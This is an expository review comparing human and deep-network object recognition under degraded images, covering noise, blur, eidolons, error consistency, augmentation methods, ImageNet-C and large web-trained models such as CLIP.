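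Each experiment by Geirhos and colleagues had only three to six observers, all students, and one of the authors took part in all but the eidolon tests. So few people cannot represent the range of human vision, but they can establish a large difference if each sees enough images. The five observers in the noise experiment contributed 800 trials at each noise level. The standard error from the number of trials alone is about 1.5 percentage points, while the gap between people and VGG-16 is 31 points. Dodge and Karam's two groups of observers, who saw other images under other conditions, also did much better than standard networks.

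### Poor and uneven lighting

None of these experiments tested vision in dim light. Geirhos and colleagues left out the 5% of photographs that were unusually dark or bright, because observers adapt to the screen's average brightness and might therefore find such pictures harder. The screen averaged about 41 candelas per square metre, which is bright enough for ordinary daytime vision. At night, the noise and loss of detail arise in the eye itself, and people rely on different receptors, the rods, so results from grainy pictures may not apply to vision in the dark.

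Uneven light is another problem, because a dark patch in an image can be a dark surface or a pale one in shadow. *Constancy* means seeing an object's colour or lightness as stable when the illumination changes. *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy* (Flachot, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared people with a network on computer-generated scenes of simple matte objects. One grey patch lay in the shadow of a large sphere and another under a lamp. Observers adjusted the second patch until it seemed the same shade of grey as the first.

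The researchers scored each match with the Thouless ratio,

τ = (log *r<sub>m</sub>* − log *r*<sub>0</sub>) / (log *r*<sub>1</sub> − log *r*<sub>0</sub>),

where *r*<sub>1</sub> is the true reflectance of the shaded patch (the share of light it reflects), *r<sub>m</sub>* is the reflectance the observer chose, and *r*<sub>0</sub> is the choice that would make the two patches send equal light to the eye. Suppose that the shaded patch reflects 40% of the light and the other patch receives twice as much light. Someone with perfect constancy chooses 40% (τ = 1), and someone who merely equates the light chooses 20% (τ = 0). A choice of 25% gives τ = 0.32.

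That was also the average of the seven people in the analysis, although the paper gives 0.38 elsewhere. The network averaged 0.79, equivalent to choosing about 35% in this example. The network also used different cues from people. When the researchers made the contrast between a patch and its immediate surroundings uninformative, the human average dropped to 0.09, while the network's hardly changed. Removing the shadows on the floor worsened the network's performance but made little difference to people's.

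Human vision is therefore not always better than a network's in difficult conditions. But this network had trained on about 121,000 scenes of the same type, with the correct reflectance supplied for every pixel, and the flat, simplified scenes probably lacked cues that people normally use. The task was also to judge a shade of grey, not to recognise an object. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* tested recognition and found that shading and the shadows on an object's own surface help both people and networks. People benefited mainly when they saw an object from an unusual angle, where its outline is a poor guide to its shape, whereas networks benefited most when the angle was familiar. This suggests that the networks were matching patterns of light and dark similar to those in their training images.

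### Eidolons and the exposure argument

Hardly anyone can have practised on eidolons, a type of distorted image. Geirhos and colleagues therefore use them to answer the objection that people do better than networks because they have been exposed to distortions such as fog and snow.

The program that makes eidolons has a setting called reach, which controls how strongly it displaces the parts of an image, and one called coherence, which controls how well it preserves local structure. With full coherence and a reach of 8, people got 75.3% right and the three networks averaged 38.3%. People also did better than the networks at two lower coherence settings, which make the images look quite different. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues gave the everyday example of someone who has never been in a shower of confetti but can still recognise objects at a carnival parade.

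The eidolon result makes it unlikely that people are robust only to the exact distortions they have practised. It is weaker evidence against the broader idea that they draw on practice with similar distortions. Confetti hides small, scattered parts of a scene, much as snowflakes and falling leaves do, and eidolons are meant to look like things in peripheral vision.

However, the resemblance to peripheral vision may help people less than it seems to, because they looked straight at the eidolons in the experiments. Practice with objects at the edge of view trains the brain to interpret signals from the outer retina, and this skill may not transfer to signals from the centre. Researchers could test whether the resemblance helps by rating how closely different eidolons match peripheral vision and checking whether people's advantage over networks is greatest for the closest matches.

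Observers also gained some experience during the experiment. Each completed 3,840 eidolon trials in three sessions, many with only slight distortion. They got no feedback on individual answers in the main trials, but people can adapt to a distortion without it. Results from the first few dozen trials would show how well they recognised eidolons before they could adapt.

A degradation that looks unfamiliar can also be statistically similar to a familiar one. If the noise in each pixel is independent, averaging nine neighbouring pixels cuts its typical size to a third, whether the noise is uniform or comes from photons. An observer who had learned or inherited the habit of averaging in dim light would therefore also cope better with uniform noise on a screen. But a network that Geirhos and colleagues retrained on salt-and-pepper noise in 2018 was still close to guessing under uniform noise,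 so similar statistics are not enough for every learner. If people do extend their experience of photon noise to other kinds, their ability to do so also needs an explanation, and it could itself be inherited.

In the other 2018 tests, which give only a rough check, familiarity did not predict the size of people's advantage over networks very well. The advantage was small under phase noise, which has no obvious natural counterpart, and large under blur, which people experience every day. But it was also small for low contrast, which is common in fog, and large for high-pass filtering, which leaves little more than edges on a grey background. The margins are also hard to compare because the manipulations destroy different amounts of useful information. In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, for example, 20 observers did better in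 pixel-by-pixel noise than in noise made by scrambling the wave patterns of an image. Networks trained on noise also did worse with the scrambled kind, so unfamiliarity may not be the reason.

### Error consistency

Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on quite different images. *Error consistency* is how far they err on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure it with Cohen's kappa:

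κ = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>).

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the proportion of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. The agreement expected by chance is *c*<sub>exp</sub> = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>), where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two observers' accuracies.

Suppose one observer gets 160 of 200 images right and another gets 140, so their accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7. If their errors were unrelated, they would be expected to agree on 0.56 + 0.06 = 62% of the images. Instead, both are right on 131 images and both are wrong on 31, so they agree on 81%. Kappa is then (0.81 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) = 0.5. It is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when two observers fail on exactly the same images.

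On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. Networks agreed with each other far more than people did. The kappa was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the primate visual system. CORnet-S was no closer to people than ResNet-50 was. Human and network results were closer together for black silhouettes. All of these pictures remove or replace texture rather than adding noise or blur.

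Kappa does not fully remove the effect of accuracy. Under moderate noise, people got 75.1% right and VGG-16 got 44.0%. Even if VGG-16 had succeeded only on images that people also recognised, agreement could not exceed 69%, and kappa could not exceed about 0.41. Two people usually have similar accuracies, so the kappa between them can be higher.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out this problem and also note that studies often reported kappa without any measure of uncertainty. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the trials at random and recalculating kappa. In their simulations, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials. When they reanalysed a large set of human and network results on distorted images, the overall gap between people and networks remained, but many differences between networks were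 not statistically significant.

Low error consistency is good evidence that people and these networks recognise objects in different ways, but it doesn't show why they differ. The human eye and brain are built differently from a convolutional network and have had different experience, and either difference alone might produce different errors. A high kappa would not prove that people and networks work the same way, since Geirhos and colleagues note that two systems can give the same answers by different methods.

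The brief display and the mask do not remove this ambiguity either. They make conditions more equal only while the image is being processed, and every adult comes to the test with both inherited structure and decades of practice.

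## Adding degraded images to a network's training

If people are robust because they have practised on degraded images, training a network on such images should help it too. It does, and a network can do better than people on the exact type of degradation it was trained on. How much the training helps with other types depends on how strong and varied the degradations in the training images are, and on how closely those images resemble the test images.

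### One degradation, two, or all but one

Alongside their 2018 human experiments, Geirhos and colleagues trained twenty networks from scratch on altered photographs. Each was a ResNet-50 with 16 outputs, one for each category in the human task, instead of the usual 1,000. The photographs came from the matching ImageNet categories, which contain roughly 250,000 pictures, about a fifth of the collection. They were used in nine versions: ordinary colour, greyscale, low contrast, blur, high-pass filtering, phase noise, rotation, uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise. Each time a photograph came up in training, the program altered it afresh, at a strength drawn at random from the levels in the test. The researchers left out eidolons because they took too long to generate.

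Nine of the networks were each trained on a single version of the images, for 100 passes. They did much better than the human observers on their own type of image, except that people had not been tested on salt-and-pepper noise. A plain ResNet-50 can therefore cope with strong noise or blur, without feedback connections or anything else peculiar to the brain, as long as it has been trained on that type of degradation.

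Training a network on one kind of degradation helped it only slightly with a few others, and on some it did worse than a network trained on ordinary colour photographs. Uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise look much alike to people, yet a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

Nine more networks trained for 200 passes on images that were half uniform noise and half a second version, usually a different one. They did better than the specialists, even on a few degradations that were in neither half. But the one network with uniform noise in both halves also did better than the uniform-noise specialist. Geirhos and colleagues therefore think much of the improvement may have come from the longer training.

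The last two networks were each trained on eight of the nine versions, one without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise. Both became highly accurate on all eight versions, but they got only 11–14% of images right under the noise left out of their training. Guessing gives 6.25%, and a specialist scored above 70%.

Training now gave the networks an advantage over people. A specialist processed about 25 million images in training (100 passes through 250,000 photographs), most of them degraded in the same way as the test images. No human observer had nearly as much practice with uniform noise. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that augmentation alone may not be enough for general robustness, because nobody can train a network on an unlimited number of possible distortions.

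### The ImageNet-C benchmark

Most later studies use a common test called ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it by applying 15 types of corruption, at five strengths each, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which gives 3.75 million test images. The types fall into four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise (photon noise) and impulse noise (a coloured version of salt-and-pepper noise).
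- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changes of brightness.
- **Digital:** changes of contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each network's errors with those of AlexNet. If *E<sub>s,c</sub>* is a network's error rate on corruption *c* at strength *s*, its corruption error is

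CE<sub>*c*</sub> = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *E<sub>s,c</sub>* / Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *E<sub>s,c</sub>*<sup>AlexNet</sup>,

usually multiplied by 100. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 gets about 71% of images wrong and AlexNet 88.6%, so ResNet-50's corruption error is 71/88.6, or 80. The mean over all 15 types is the mean corruption error. It is 100 for AlexNet by definition and 76.7 for a standard ResNet-50. A network can lower this score just by becoming more accurate on clean images, and many later papers also give plain accuracy, which makes it possible to calculate relative robustness.

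Hendrycks and Dietterich advise against training on the test corruptions, but researchers can follow this advice and still train a network on very similar images. Their advice does not exclude uniform noise, for instance, even though the test includes Gaussian noise. They also supply one extra type of corruption for each group, such as speckle noise for the noise group.

### Tuned noise

Plain Gaussian noise was more useful than the 2018 results suggested. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) further trained a ResNet-50 that had already learned from ordinary photographs. They left half of each batch clean and added noise to the other half, drawing a random number for each pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The choice of σ mattered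 a great deal. The best value was about 0.5, higher than any of the benchmark's five levels of Gaussian noise (0.08 to 0.38).

They also trained a small second network to generate noise that makes the classifier fail as often as possible, while training the classifier to label the noisy images correctly. They limited the overall size of the noise so that the generator could not succeed just by hiding the picture. They also kept training the classifier on noise from earlier versions of the generator, so that it would not lose its ability to handle that noise. After this training, the Gaussian noise needed to make the network misclassify a typical image was about 3.5 times as large as for a standard network. Training on ordinary Gaussian noise gave a factor of 1.9.

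The table gives the accuracies Rusak and colleagues report for ResNet-50, including those for two methods from other groups. Relative robustness is accuracy on the 12 corruptions other than noise, divided by accuracy on clean images.

| Training | Clean | All 15 corruptions | 12 without noise | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% | 0.56 |
| Ordinary and restyled photographs | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% | 0.62 |
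| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 0.65 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% | 0.62 |
| Adversarial noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% | 0.63 |
| Adversarial noise (with local patterns) and restyled photographs | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% | 0.68 |

The averages imply that Gaussian training raised accuracy on the three noise types from about 27% to 59%. Some of this gain must have come from shot and impulse noise. Even if the network had done as well under Gaussian noise as on clean images, it would still have averaged about 50% on those two types, compared with about 26% for the standard network. So training on one type of noise can help with another. On the 12 other corruptions, the gain was only 4.8 percentage points.

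Rusak and colleagues attribute the contrast with 2018 to the far more severe noise used then. The 2018 networks also started from random parameters, and even those that trained on eight versions got ordinary colour photographs only about an eighth of the time. Any of these differences might have mattered. The 2018 failure resulted partly from how the networks were trained and was not a general limit of networks like ResNet-50.

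### AugMix

Training a network on noise that resembles the test noise is an obvious way to do well on the test. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this in *AugMix* by using no noise or blur. They also removed operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as changes of contrast and brightness, and kept others such as rotation and posterising, which reduces the number of shades.

The AugMix program makes three altered copies of each photograph, applying one to three randomly chosen operations to each copy. It then averages the copies with random weights and blends the result with the original. Blending gives varied images in which the object is still recognisable, whereas a long series of operations can make a photograph unrecognisable.

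The program makes two such blends of every photograph and adds a term to the loss that penalises the network for treating them differently from the original. This term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It takes the network's three sets of probabilities, averages them into *M*, and measures how far each lies from *M*:

JS = ⅓ [KL(*p*<sub>0</sub> ‖ *M*) + KL(*p*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *M*) + KL(*p*<sub>2</sub> ‖ *M*)],

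where KL(*p* ‖ *M*) = Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln(*p<sub>i</sub>*/*M<sub>i</sub>*). Suppose there are only two categories, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.5 for each blend. The divergence is then about 0.09, and it falls to 0 if all three probabilities agree.

On a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, AugMix reduced the average error of four networks from 29.0% to 12.5%. One network improved on every corruption at every strength. The gain on ImageNet-C was smaller but considerable, and AugMix did better than training with Gaussian noise on the 12 corruptions without noise. It also slightly improved accuracy on clean images.

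This is better evidence of general robustness than the noise results, because the training images contained none of the test corruptions. But Rusak and colleagues note that posterised pictures look rather like JPEG-compressed ones, so the training images may still have contained distortions similar to those in the test.

### Restyled images and shape bias

A different approach is to change which image features the network relies on. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) showed that standard networks rely heavily on texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50.

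To make texture useless for recognition, researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur, for example, keeps its outline but might get the brushstrokes of a seascape. Networks that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among their first five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of restyled ones. To recognize the restyled pictures, a network therefore has to combine information over larger areas.

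A ResNet-50 trained only on restyled pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more robust than the standard network to nearly all of the degradations from the 2018 human experiments, including uniform noise, low contrast and eidolons, even though it hadn't trained on any of them. On some it matched or outperformed people. This is the clearest exception to the pessimistic conclusions of 2018, because much the same group found it using the same kinds of distortion. However, the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both ordinary and restyled photographs raised this to 74.6%.

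Geirhos and colleagues attribute the robustness to the stronger shape bias, but blur is a problem for this explanation. The outline survives blur, so a network that relies on shape should cope well with it, yet blur was the only degradation on which the restyled network did worse than the standard one. The researchers suggest this is because paintings contain too much fine detail. If so, the network had learned to rely on sharp edges to recognise shapes. Restyling also gives a network far more varied colours and surfaces, which could improve robustness independently of any shape bias.

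### Similarity between training and test images

The gains on ImageNet-C could mean that augmentation makes networks robust in general, or that the training images happen to resemble the test images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tried to separate these explanations in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. In their first experiment, they trained networks on images made by overlaying several copies of a picture, each altered by small geometric changes such as shifts. These networks became much better at recognising motion-blurred images, although no training image had motion blur. Networks trained on overlaid colour changes did not improve. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture smears it, and the result looks much like blur.

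They then measured similarity with the help of a standard network. They put photographs through it with and without an alteration, and took the average change in the activity of its last hidden layer. If *f*(*a*) is this average change for one training alteration *a*, and *F<sub>c</sub>* is its average for a test corruption, the distance between a training method and the corruption is

*d* = min<sub>*a*</sub> ‖*f*(*a*) − *F<sub>c</sub>*‖.

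Because the measure takes the minimum, only the closest training alteration counts. Mintun and colleagues chose it because a network needs very few relevant examples. When they trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, the error under impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

To test the measure, they trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks generally did better on corruptions closer to their training images. However, the measure failed to predict errors under changes of brightness, and it depends on what a network treats as similar, which may differ from people's judgments.

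Finally, the researchers invented 30 corruptions and picked the 10 least similar to ImageNet-C, which include sparkles, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, and several kinds of patterned noise. They decided how to select them before looking at how the augmentation methods performed. They adjusted the strengths so that a standard ResNet-50 made about as many errors on the new set (57.7%) as on the old one (58.1%). The table shows by how many percentage points each augmentation method lowered the error.

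| Method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise in random patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Restyled and ordinary photographs | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Adversarial noise with local patterns | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

(DeepAugment alters a picture's representation inside another network and turns the result back into an image.)

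Every augmentation method lost part of its advantage on the new corruptions, from less than half for AugMix to nearly seven-eighths for noise in patches. Five robust networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation, including one pretrained on a huge set of loosely labelled images, showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions are not simply harder for every robust network.

The results also varied widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by 31 points on one kind of patterned noise but by about 2 on dark sparkles. One of the ten "dissimilar" corruptions looks like impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues admit that their measure may have failed there. Without that corruption and the checkerboard, training with noise in patches was no better than ordinary training, and AugMix's gain shrank to about 3 points.

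Augmentation thus mostly makes networks robust to degradations like those in training, as Hasson and colleagues' idea of direct fit would predict. The broader methods still have some advantage on degradations unlike those in training. Breadth may help mainly because a varied set of alterations is more likely to include something close to the degradations in the test, and Mintun and colleagues found that irrelevant alterations do little harm.

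### Human thresholds for noise

In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) tested whether noise training also makes networks resemble people. They measured the share of signal in each image, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean picture, and found the level at which each observer got half the answers right. People needed 0.255 in Gaussian noise, which is independent in every pixel, and 0.315 in noise made by scrambling an image's wave patterns. Standard networks needed more signal in both cases, at 0.535 and 0.446, and did worse in Gaussian noise than in scrambled noise, whereas people did better.

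The researchers then trained VGG-19 on clean pictures and on pictures with either kind of noise. The network needed less signal than any of the 20 observers and, like them, now performed better with independent noise than with the other kind. Standard networks apparently don't average over neighbouring pixels to reduce independent noise.

In a second experiment, 20 people watched each of 800 pictures slowly emerge from noise and pressed a key as soon as they could name the object. Their thresholds for individual pictures correlated with VGG-19's at 0.24 after the network was trained on clean images and at 0.53 after it was trained on noisy images, a rise from about 6% to 28% of variance explained. When Jang and colleagues split the observers into two groups, the groups' average thresholds correlated at 0.94, so noise training left most of the variation in thresholds that people share unexplained.

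They also tested whether training on one kind of degradation helped with others. Networks trained on Gaussian noise did well on salt-and-pepper noise, a transfer that had failed completely in 2018. However, training on either Gaussian or scrambled noise alone improved performance on that noise but not on the other, and training on scrambled noise made blurred images harder to recognise. A network trained on both was better than a standard one at recognising vehicles in 102 real photographs taken in bad weather, and equally good in clear conditions. Training on artificial noise can therefore help with at least some natural degradations, although the test covered only eight kinds of vehicle.

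### Training on blur

Blur is much more common than strong noise in everyday vision, so training on it may be more realistic. Jang and Tong trained eight kinds of network from scratch on three sets of greyscale pictures. One set was clear. In the "weak blur" set, 69.4% of pictures were clear and most of the rest were only slightly blurred. The researchers based these proportions on measurements of how far out of focus objects are just before people look at them, during tasks such as making a sandwich. In the "strong blur" set, 80% of pictures were blurred, some of them heavily, to imitate the poor resolution of peripheral vision.

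The researchers tested the networks on the 15 main corruptions and the four extra ones. Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of the 19. Training on strong blur made networks far more robust to every kind of blur and pixel noise, and helped with JPEG compression and pixelation. It did not help with fog, frost, snow, brightness or low contrast. If people had practised only on blurred images, we would expect them to see poorly through fog.

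Training on strong blur also raised shape bias to more than 60%, while weak blur raised it only slightly. This is probably because blur removes fine detail. Networks trained on strong blur responded most to coarse patterns, while standard networks responded most to fine ones. Unlike the network trained on restyled pictures, the strong-blur networks had both a stronger shape bias and robustness to blur. But they still performed poorly on fog, which suggests that shape bias alone does not produce general robustness.

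The blur-trained networks also made mistakes on more of the same images as people did. Jang and Tong compared the networks with people on 17 sets of altered pictures, only one of which used blur. Error consistency with people was highest for the networks trained on strong blur and lowest for the standard networks. Part of this improvement could reflect the networks' greater accuracy.

### Brain responses

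Both studies also compared the networks with brains. In the noise study, Jang and colleagues scanned eight people while they looked at 16 pictures, each shown clean and in both kinds of noise. For every pair of the 48 resulting images, they calculated how similar the responses were in a given part of the brain and in each layer of a network, then correlated the brain's similarities with each layer's. From the fourth layer onwards, the noise-trained network resembled the human brain more closely than a network with the same amount of extra training on clean pictures.

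Noise disrupted the standard network's activity more and more from layer to layer, but in the noise-trained network the effect of Gaussian noise shrank, as if later layers were averaging it away. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports a problem similar to the standard network's, with features that withstand Gaussian noise and fog becoming scarcer in the deeper parts of a network. The paper describes augmentation as a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness.

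Blur training gave more mixed results. It improved the match with human brain scans, including scans of people looking at noisy pictures. In monkeys, it helped predict the responses of individual neurons in the first two visual areas, V1 and V2. But it made no difference in V4 or the inferotemporal cortex, later areas more closely involved in recognising objects.

A match of this kind does not show how the brain came to respond as it does. Thompson's (2021) commentary on the noise study, *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, presents robustness to noise as a way to investigate the mechanisms of object recognition, but how a mechanism works is a separate question from how it arose. A brain that inherited wiring for averaging over larger and larger areas could suppress noise in the same way as one that learned to.

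### Strength of the training images

The degradation in training may need to be severe. *Better Models Through Worse Images* (Parde, Zhao and Tong, 2026) compared training on blur, Gaussian noise, uniform noise and simulated snow, fog and rain. Twenty people per condition watched pictures emerge gradually from blur or noise, and the researchers found corresponding thresholds for AlexNet and VGG-19. Blur training gave the broadest gains, helping with both blur and noise. Noise training improved robustness greatly to noise and modestly to blur. Weather training helped noticeably less.

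Parde and colleagues think that weather training helped less because it degraded the pictures less. Networks that trained on milder noise were also much less robust, which supports their explanation. Rusak and colleagues likewise got their best results with noise stronger than the benchmark's. But noise can be too strong for a network to learn well. In the 2021 study, VGG-19 learned poorly when the signal's share fell to 0.1.

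Another possible reason is that the test used blur and noise, which resemble each other more than either resembles snow. A test with foggy or snowy pictures might have favoured weather training. All the degraded training sets brought the networks' thresholds closer to people's, and noise gave the best match. Broad robustness therefore did not correspond exactly to similarity to people. The study has so far appeared only as a conference abstract without numerical results, so the size of these differences is unknown.

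### Trained, similar and unseen degradations

Augmentation lets networks match people, and often outperform them, on the degradations they trained on. The 2018 specialists and the noise-trained VGG-19 both outperformed human observers. Dodge and Karam's networks still did worse than people, but they had only a few training photographs per category.

Augmentation greatly improves networks' accuracy on degradations similar to those in training, but how much of the gap between networks and people remains is unclear. Rusak, Mintun and their colleagues compared networks only with other networks. Accuracy on noisy images rose from 27% to 59%, but people might score higher or lower than 59% on the same images with the same 1,000 categories.

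On degradations unlike those in training, augmentation usually narrows the gap between networks and people without closing it. The restyled network surpassed people on a few distortions, so a network can generalise that well. No method did so reliably, though, and the usual gain on dissimilar corruptions was a few percentage points. People are not known to cope equally well with every new degradation either. To compare people fairly with augmented networks, researchers would have to test both on corruptions like Mintun and colleagues' sparkles and checkerboards.

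### From networks to people

Networks can learn to handle the degradations they are trained on, which shows that experience can produce robustness in a system with little built-in structure. This removes one argument that human robustness is inherited, which is that no learner could acquire it from examples. But if training a network corresponds partly to evolution, as Zador suggests, this result does not show that people acquire robustness within their own lifetimes.

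Jang and colleagues "speculate" that people acquire robustness to noise at least partly through experience. They cite research in which adults became much better at distinguishing faces in noise over several training sessions. Practice helped, but those adults already had robust vision when they started, so it might have refined an inherited ability.

Jang and Tong go further and argue that everyday blur probably has a primary role in making human vision robust. But in their own comparison, the weak-blur set, which they based on measurements of everyday defocus, had modest effects, and the large effects required a set in which four out of five pictures were blurred. They justify the heavier blur by the low resolution of peripheral vision. A person can usually look straight at a blurred object a moment later and see what it was, whereas the network got each blurred picture separately with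 a label. The network experiments also do not show whether people's practice at the edge of view carries over to the centre.

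## Networks trained on millions or billions of web images

Some networks trained on very large image collections, many taken from the web, recognise degraded images at least as well as people do. Unlike with augmentation, researchers did not choose the degraded images in these collections. The networks may succeed because they learn general visual features from varied data, or because the collections already contain pictures much like the test images.

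### Fifty-two models compared with people

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, repeated the 2018 human experiments on a larger scale. Ninety people completed 85,120 trials in the laboratory. As before, they saw each picture for 200 ms, followed by a mask, and chose among 16 categories. This time, people and networks both got images of 224 by 224 pixels, and several people saw the same pictures, which makes it possible to compare errors image by image.

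Twelve of the 17 test sets were adapted from work published in 2018 and included uniform noise, blur, low contrast, rotation and three kinds of eidolon distortion. The other five contained sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, restyled pictures, and pictures in which shape and texture conflict.

Of the 52 models, 24 were standard convolutional networks, and the rest differed in design, training method or amount of data. These others included vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information from all of them at every layer. OpenAI's CLIP contains such a transformer and learned from 400 million captioned images. Noisy Student is a large convolutional network that learned partly from labels produced by another network. The table shows some of the results.

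| Model | Training images | Average accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50 (BiT-M version) | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL version) | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L) | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
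| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

CLIP came close to people's average accuracy, ViT-L exceeded it, and Noisy Student exceeded it by a large margin. These averages leave out the easiest condition in each of the twelve sets from 2018, and any condition in which people scored below 20%.

Models did better than people on 12 of the 17 sets, including uniform noise, low contrast, rotation and all three kinds of eidolon. Researchers had earlier used eidolons as evidence that people have a general ability networks lack. Geirhos and colleagues think CLIP is unlikely to have trained on eidolons, though it probably had more exposure to greyscale and low-contrast pictures.

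People still outperformed the large models on blurred images, sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes and the conflict pictures. All five remove fine texture or make it misleading, so the models may still have relied on texture more than people do. Restyled pictures don't fit this pattern, because models outperformed people on them even though their texture is also misleading.

The amount of training data had the largest effect on accuracy. In a statistical analysis of all 52 models, those trained on large datasets were significantly more accurate, while transformers had no significant overall advantage over convolutional networks. The benefit of more data seems to shrink as the dataset grows, based on three versions of ResNet-50. Going from 1.3 to 14 million images added 9.5 percentage points, and going from 14 to 940 million added only 2.3, although the training methods also differed.

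The 14 million images came from the full ImageNet database rather than an unfiltered web collection. If those pictures are mostly as sharp and well lit as the usual 1.3 million, exposure to degraded images probably does not explain the 9.5-point gain.

A large training set was not always enough, however. A version of CLIP built around a ResNet-50 instead of a transformer did poorly on nearly all the degraded images. To test whether CLIP's advantage came from better labels, Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. This network was no more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50.

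### Errors and shape bias

The large models still made different errors from people. CLIP had the highest average error consistency with people, at 0.281, but people agreed with one another considerably more. Noisy Student was the most accurate model but had lower error consistency with people than the ordinary ResNet-50. A difference in accuracy limits kappa, the measure of error consistency, but it can't fully explain these low scores, because kappa can still reach about 0.65 when a person gets 70% right and a network 83%.

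The results were better on sketches, where some models trained on large collections, including CLIP, were nearly as consistent with people as people were with each other. More accurate models also made more human-like errors on the five sets where people were ahead, but not on the other twelve.

A network's training data seems to influence its errors more than its design does. On edge drawings, agreement between the errors of ResNet-50 and VGG-16, both trained on ordinary photographs, was high (kappa 0.68). Agreement was only 0.10 between two ResNet-50s when one was trained on restyled photographs instead. The difference was much smaller for silhouettes (0.71 against 0.67). Some of the disagreement between people and networks might therefore come from their different visual experience rather than from differences between brains and networks.

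No model had as strong a shape bias as people. The networks that came closest included some with adversarial training, which exposes a network to small image changes designed to make it fail. With more intense adversarial training, the shape bias grew stronger, but average accuracy on randomly degraded images fell, from 54.5% without this training to 50.1% with the most intense version. As with the blur-trained networks that failed in fog, a strong shape bias did not produce general robustness.

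### Distortions that are rare on the web

Large models may have already seen the kinds of noise and blur used in older tests during training. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, for the names of the corruptions in ImageNet-C and related terms. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, but the search did not measure how common such pictures are.

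They therefore designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic:** small pictures of similar colour replace the tiles of the image.
- **Glitched:** parts of the image shift sideways, with altered colours and horizontal lines on top.
- **Vertical lines:** bent line segments replace the image.
- **Geometric shapes:** overlapping squares, circles and stars cover the object.
- **Stickers:** patches of other images cover the object.
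- **Luminance checkerboard:** neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker.

To check that the new images were less familiar, the researchers used CLIP to turn images into lists of features and compared the average and spread of those features between collections. The distance from LAION was about 70 for the new images and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

Nineteen people then completed 11,400 trials, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. Li and colleagues compared the best person with the best of 58 models in each condition. They did about equally well on mosaics, glitched images and vertical lines, although the best person outperformed every model on the strongest vertical lines. On the other three distortions, the best model was far ahead. The best model can differ between conditions, so this does not show that any single network outperforms people throughout.

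People had more than twelve times as long to look as in the 2021 experiments, so short displays are not the only reason that models can outperform them. The models may also have used information that people ignore, and Li and colleagues suspect that they used the background. Error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, similar to the range for older networks.

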